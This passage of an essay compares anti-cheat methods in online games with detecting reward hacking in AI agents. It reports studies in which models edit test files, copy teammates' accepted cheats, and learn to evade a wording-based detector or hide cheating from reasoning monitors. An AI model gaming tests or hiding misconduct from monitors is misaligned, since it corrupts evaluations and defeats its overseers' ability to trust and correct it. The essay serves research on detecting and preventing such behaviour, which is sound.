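Suppose a cheat does eight things that an anti-cheat system might notice, and one of them triggers the detection. If the game blocks the cheat immediately, its maker can find the trigger in three tests, perhaps in one evening, by ruling out half of the remaining possibilities each time. If a ban arrives a month after each test, the same search takes three months.

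A cheat maker with eight spare accounts can do better by running eight versions at once, each with a different feature switched off, to see which one survives the ban wave. Delay therefore works best when the operator also varies its length or turns on several detections at once, so that the survivors reveal less. Koskinas gives roughly this reason for "obfuscating and delaying" Riot's response. Valve's *I've been VAC banned* says the company won't disclose which program caused a ban. This also leaves a wrongly banned player with little information about the cause.

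Delayed bans let cheaters spoil more games for honest players. In 2024, the median *Valorant* cheater completed six games before a ban. With five opponents in each game, that cheater spoiled 30 games for other people, not counting teammates. In *League of Legends*, Vanguard cut the number of games before a ban from more than 45 to fewer than ten, and the remaining delay is mostly deliberate. Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins in */dev*, says that if Riot bans people too quickly, cheat makers update sooner and Riot then takes longer to detect the new version.

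Riot decided to restore the rank that victims lost in games with a cheater, though it can't give back the time they spent. Quick bans also have a side effect that Koskinas calls "ragehacking". Cheaters who expect a ban within a few games stop hiding and cheat as hard as they can until it comes.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence, since a detection method can't deter people who haven't heard of it. Activision publicly announced that it could detect devices that players plug in to gain an unfair advantage, and use of the devices fell by 59% in two weeks. Of the users it caught, 43% used one again. Activision also reports that cheat makers began looking for a way around the detection as soon as they heard about it. Valve normally bans people quietly, but according to GameSpot's *Valve Bans More Than 40,000 Players In Huge Dota 2 Cheater Purge*, it publicised its honeypot bans to warn other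 players, including professionals.

### Cheaters who stay in the game

Activision leaves some confirmed cheaters in the game to study their software, and makes them less dangerous to limit the harm of waiting to ban them. Activision (2022) says that data from cheaters' machines makes its ban waves more effective, and that it tries to stop those players from taking wins from others in the meantime.

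The handicaps differ in how easily a cheater can notice them. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2022) describes one called Damage Shield, which makes a cheater's bullets do very little harm, and which the cheater eventually notices. Another, Cloaking, makes honest players vanish from the cheater's view, and a third takes away the cheater's weapons, which is hard to miss. Activision dropped a handicap called Quicksand, which slowed cheaters and scrambled their controls, because seeing an enemy move so slowly distracted honest players.

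One handicap is a decoy that only the suspect's machine receives. It copies a real player's movements and can be placed where only someone with a wallhack would react to it. Normally the cheat maker changes the cheat's behaviour and the operator has to detect it. Durst and Taylor (2023), in *Reversing Anti-Cheat's Detection-Generation Cycle With Configurable Hallucinations*, argue that decoys reverse these roles, because the operator changes the decoys' behaviour and the cheat maker has to work out which players are real. The traps that testers plant for agents could work the same way if the testers keep changing them.

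### Five responses to an agent's exploit

Someone training an agent has a different set of options, which can be combined:

- Discard the run, as a builder can do with doubtful cases. *HackTrace*, discussed below, mentions research that filters flagged runs in a similar way.
- Penalise the run. Training then pushes the agent away from whatever the detector flagged.
- Repair the environment. This is the equivalent of a patch, and the agent learns nothing about the detector from it.
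- Retrain. The builder goes back to a copy of the agent saved before the exploit became common, and continues from there in the repaired environment. This is the closest equivalent of a ban, and it can be expensive.
- Hold a detector back. The builder runs it on the agent's trajectories to measure cheating, but never lets its output affect training.

Discarding looks neutral but, like a penalty, it can push the agent towards exploits that the detector misses, since those still score 1.

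A penalty at every training step gives a model much more feedback about the detector than a delayed ban gives a cheat maker. The ban arrives late, carries one bit of information and covers weeks of play, so the cheat maker has to guess what caused it. The penalty arrives with every attempt, often as a number that shows how suspicious the attempt looked, as if a game sent the cheat maker a suspicion score after every match. A short training run of 120 steps with eight attempts each delivers 960 of these scores.

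Keeping the detector's code secret doesn't help much here because the agent can learn from the scores alone, as it can with a hidden verifier. Whether it learns to work honestly or to hide its cheating better depends on which is easier for it to find.

### HackTrace: a detector used as a penalty

In the best case, the agent finds honest work easier than cheating. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) released 173,561 trajectories of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempting programming problems. The model had up to three turns to make a set of visible tests pass, and in some runs it could edit the test file as well as its solution. Twelve hidden tests per problem helped show whether a solution really worked.

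GPT-5.4 judged 136,900 of the trajectories. A simple rule labelled the rest as honest because they had failed the visible tests without changing the tests. A person checked a sample of 305 with a language model's help and agreed with 97% of the labels.

The labels mark attempts to cheat whether or not they succeeded. Suppose an agent deletes a test that its program fails, but the program still fails another one. A detector trained only on successful exploits would treat this run as honest work, although training should discourage the attempt as much as a successful one. Failed attempts are common. Among the test runs with an editable test file, 2,478 contained an attempt, but only 333 passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

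Jiang and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by measuring how often a detector rated a cheating run above an honest run on the same problem. Guessing would give 0.5. When agents could edit the tests, detectors trained on attempts scored between 0.96 and 1.00, while those trained on successes scored between 0.13 and 0.65, some much worse than guessing. The difference was smaller when agents couldn't edit the tests.

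HackTrace reads the internal numbers the model computes while writing, so it doesn't need to run the model again. Its most accurate version also uses simple features of the finished files. That version caught 99% of attempts while flagging 1% of the other runs, and took about 8 milliseconds.

The researchers then used the detector in training. An attempt's score was

*R* − *λψ*,

where *R* is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, *ψ* is the detector's rating from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. On problems kept out of training, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats when there was no penalty. With *λ* at 2 or 10, this fell to between 1% and 5%.

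The agents also passed honestly more often, in 27–32% of attempts, up from 5–8%. Some of those programs were still wrong, but the share of attempts that were honest and also passed the hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%.

Small penalties had much less effect. The table illustrates why with invented ratings of 0.9 for a cheat and 0.1 for honest work, and also lists the measured results for one version of the detector.

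| *λ* | Score of a passing cheat | Score of an honest pass | Measured cheating share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 81.3% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 29.8% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4% |
| 10 | −8 | 0 | 2.7% |

(The result for *λ* = 2 comes from a different training setup, in which 85.1% of passes were cheats without a penalty.)

When *λ* is 0.5 or 1, a caught cheat can still score higher than an honest failure, which scores 0 if its rating is 0. A very large penalty is also risky, because at *λ* = 10 a rating of just 0.1 cancels the reward for an honest pass. Honest passes still rose in this experiment, but they might not with a less accurate detector.

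It is unclear how far this result extends, because the penalty experiments used one small model and lasted at most 360 steps, and nobody deliberately tried to defeat the detector. A rival detector did about as well when the penalty was large. It works by giving the model a question about whether it responded truthfully, supplying the answer "Yes", and reading the model's internal numbers at that point. So the size of the penalty probably mattered more than the choice between these two detectors.

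The environment also strongly affects how often the agent cheats. The original instructions told it to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When the researchers removed that phrase but let the agent edit the tests, it still tried to cheat in 19.5% of runs. With neutral instructions and a read-only test file, it tried in 0.9%. The two conditions used different problems, but the gap is large enough to suggest locking the test file before penalising an agent for editing it.

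### A penalty that the agent evaded

Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler detector that uses only the words in the files. At first it rated cheats above honest work 96% of the time, but after 240 steps of training against it, that figure had dropped to 14%. The agent had mostly stopped writing comments in its code, and 339 of its 344 cheats now got a rating below 0.5. Cheating was back to 46% of the passing solutions in training.

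A detector that relies on an agent's wording is easy to evade, because the agent can change the wording without changing what the program does. Monitoring visible reasoning has a similar weakness. OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning can keep cheating without revealing it there.

The same experiment shows why it's worth keeping a detector out of training. HackTrace, which played no part in that training run, still flagged 96% of the evasive cheats while the word-based detector was failing. Someone with only the word-based detector would have seen its ratings fall and might have concluded that the agent had become honest.

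A detector can also influence training indirectly. If a builder trains 20 agents and keeps the one that the held-back detector flags least, the detector has shaped the result, though much less than a penalty at every step would. To keep the detector useful, the builder should check it rarely, look at overall rates instead of individual runs, and respond to detected exploits by repairing the environment, which is about as close as training can come to a ban wave.

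### Cheaters and detectors that learn from each other

Operators update their detectors as cheats change, and researchers have simulated what happens when both sides keep learning. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses two small games. In the first, an agent collects five items on an 11 × 11 grid with walls and lava. An honest agent sees only the 3 × 3 area in front of it, while a cheater sees the whole grid. The second game is blackjack, in which the cheater can see the dealer's hidden card and the order of the deck.

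The simulated cheater starts with two complete ways of playing, one honest and one that uses all the hidden information, and learns when to use each. Its score is what it earns in the game, minus a penalty that grows as the detector rates it more likely to be cheating. The detector trains on fresh examples of both kinds of play, and the cheater and detector take turns improving.

When the penalty was small, the cheater mostly ignored it, and the detector improved because it was exposed to a wider variety of cheating. The cheater responded to a large penalty by taking longer routes to the items or placing more cautious bets, and the detector could then barely tell it from an honest player. Even then, the cheater kept about 30% to 40% of the advantage of unrestrained cheating.

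The researchers repeated the experiment with a detector that never changed. At the same risk of detection, the cheater earned more than it had against a detector that kept learning. Updating also mattered more than the detector's design. A detector that examined the whole run beat simpler ones that examined only its length or score, but only when all of them kept learning.

These are very small worlds, with one cheater, one honest player and one detector. In a real shooter, a cheater has many more ways to hide and the detector has much more to examine, so we shouldn't expect the 30% to 40% to hold there. The general finding that a fixed detector becomes less effective over time is more believable, since it requires only a cheater who can learn from feedback.

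Park and colleagues point out that their simulation is also unrealistic in letting the cheater see the detector's exact rating, since a real cheater only finds out whether they have been banned. The assumption is quite accurate for an agent in training, however, because a penalty like HackTrace's is based on that kind of rating. In this respect the simulation may describe agents better than it describes game cheaters.

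HackTrace's fixed detector likely held up in part because a program that lists the expected answers is hard to mistake for a real solution. The simulated cheats are easier to disguise, since any player might walk straight to an item by chance. The simulated cheater could also play honestly whenever it needed to, so hiding was easy to learn. A more capable agent trained for longer might still evade HackTrace's detector.

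### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agents discussed so far adapted only to their own scores. Agents that work in teams can also copy one another, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem from *ImpossibleBench* with one faulty test, and instructions that forbade writing code for specific test inputs. It could submit honest code and fail the test, or stop and report the problem.

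When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6-luna, and the other OpenAI models followed the same pattern. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

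In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. A second AI model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file went on to cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations, and both have some support. The first is that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. When single agents had no example to copy and were told only that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. The second is that the example shows agents how to cheat. When the "accepted" labels were removed from the file but the code was left in, 74 of 84 agents still cheated.

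Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

The habit of copying accepted cheats mostly didn't carry over to a new agent. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Rewarding the copied cheats in training could make the habit permanent, but Vaid didn't test this.

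The timing of a warning matters. After a teammate warned in the team chat that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the check had not yet labelled the cheat, and 82% cheated if the check had already accepted it. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared file would also make sense, although nobody has yet shown that this stops them from spreading.

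Glitches spread among speedrunners in a partly similar way. A working example spreads further than a rumour. For example, a recording of controller inputs let other runners repeat something that had first happened by accident in *The Wind Waker*. When a moderator accepts a run, everyone also learns that its tricks are allowed in that category.

The differences are more useful for someone managing a team of agents. Speedrunners share glitches openly and argue about the rules, so a new trick usually gets a ruling that people know about. A runner has little reason to copy a trick that got someone else's run rejected, but many of Vaid's agents copied such tricks. Runners also need practice. Humans couldn't perform the flagpole trick in *Super Mario Bros.* for years, whereas an agent can copy a cheat in the next round. Someone managing agents therefore has much less time to make a ruling, and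 the check has to be right before the first cheat gets through.

### Choosing a response

The table assumes the builder can still change the environment. When they can, they should usually repair the exploit first, because a penalty leaves it in place and depends on the detector catching it every time.

| Kind of exploit | Response | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the answers or alter its score | Pause the run, repair the environment, and discard the affected attempts | Relying on a penalty while the access remains |
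| The tests accept work that doesn't do the task | Repair the tests and score stored submissions again | Blaming the agent for a score it couldn't know was wrong |
| Nobody can remove the exploit, but a detector reliably catches attempts | Penalise attempts heavily enough that a caught cheat scores below an honest failure, and watch with a second detector held back from training | A small penalty, or one based only on wording |
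| The evidence is doubtful | Discard the run and have a person examine a sample | Penalising every unusual solution |
| Only the agent's written reasoning reveals the exploit | Use the reasoning to find the flaw, then repair it | Penalising the reasoning |
| Training has already made the exploit common | Repair the environment and retrain from an earlier copy | Discarding new cases and assuming the habit will fade |
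| The cheat is in a file that other agents read | Remove it, correct any "accepted" label, warn the team, and check the agents that saw it | Marking it "rejected" and leaving it there |
| The agent reaches systems outside the task | Stop all the runs that share those systems until a person has investigated | Resuming after blocking only the known route |
| A model exploits a public benchmark | Remove the points, repair the benchmark, and test every model again | Comparing scores from before and after the repair |
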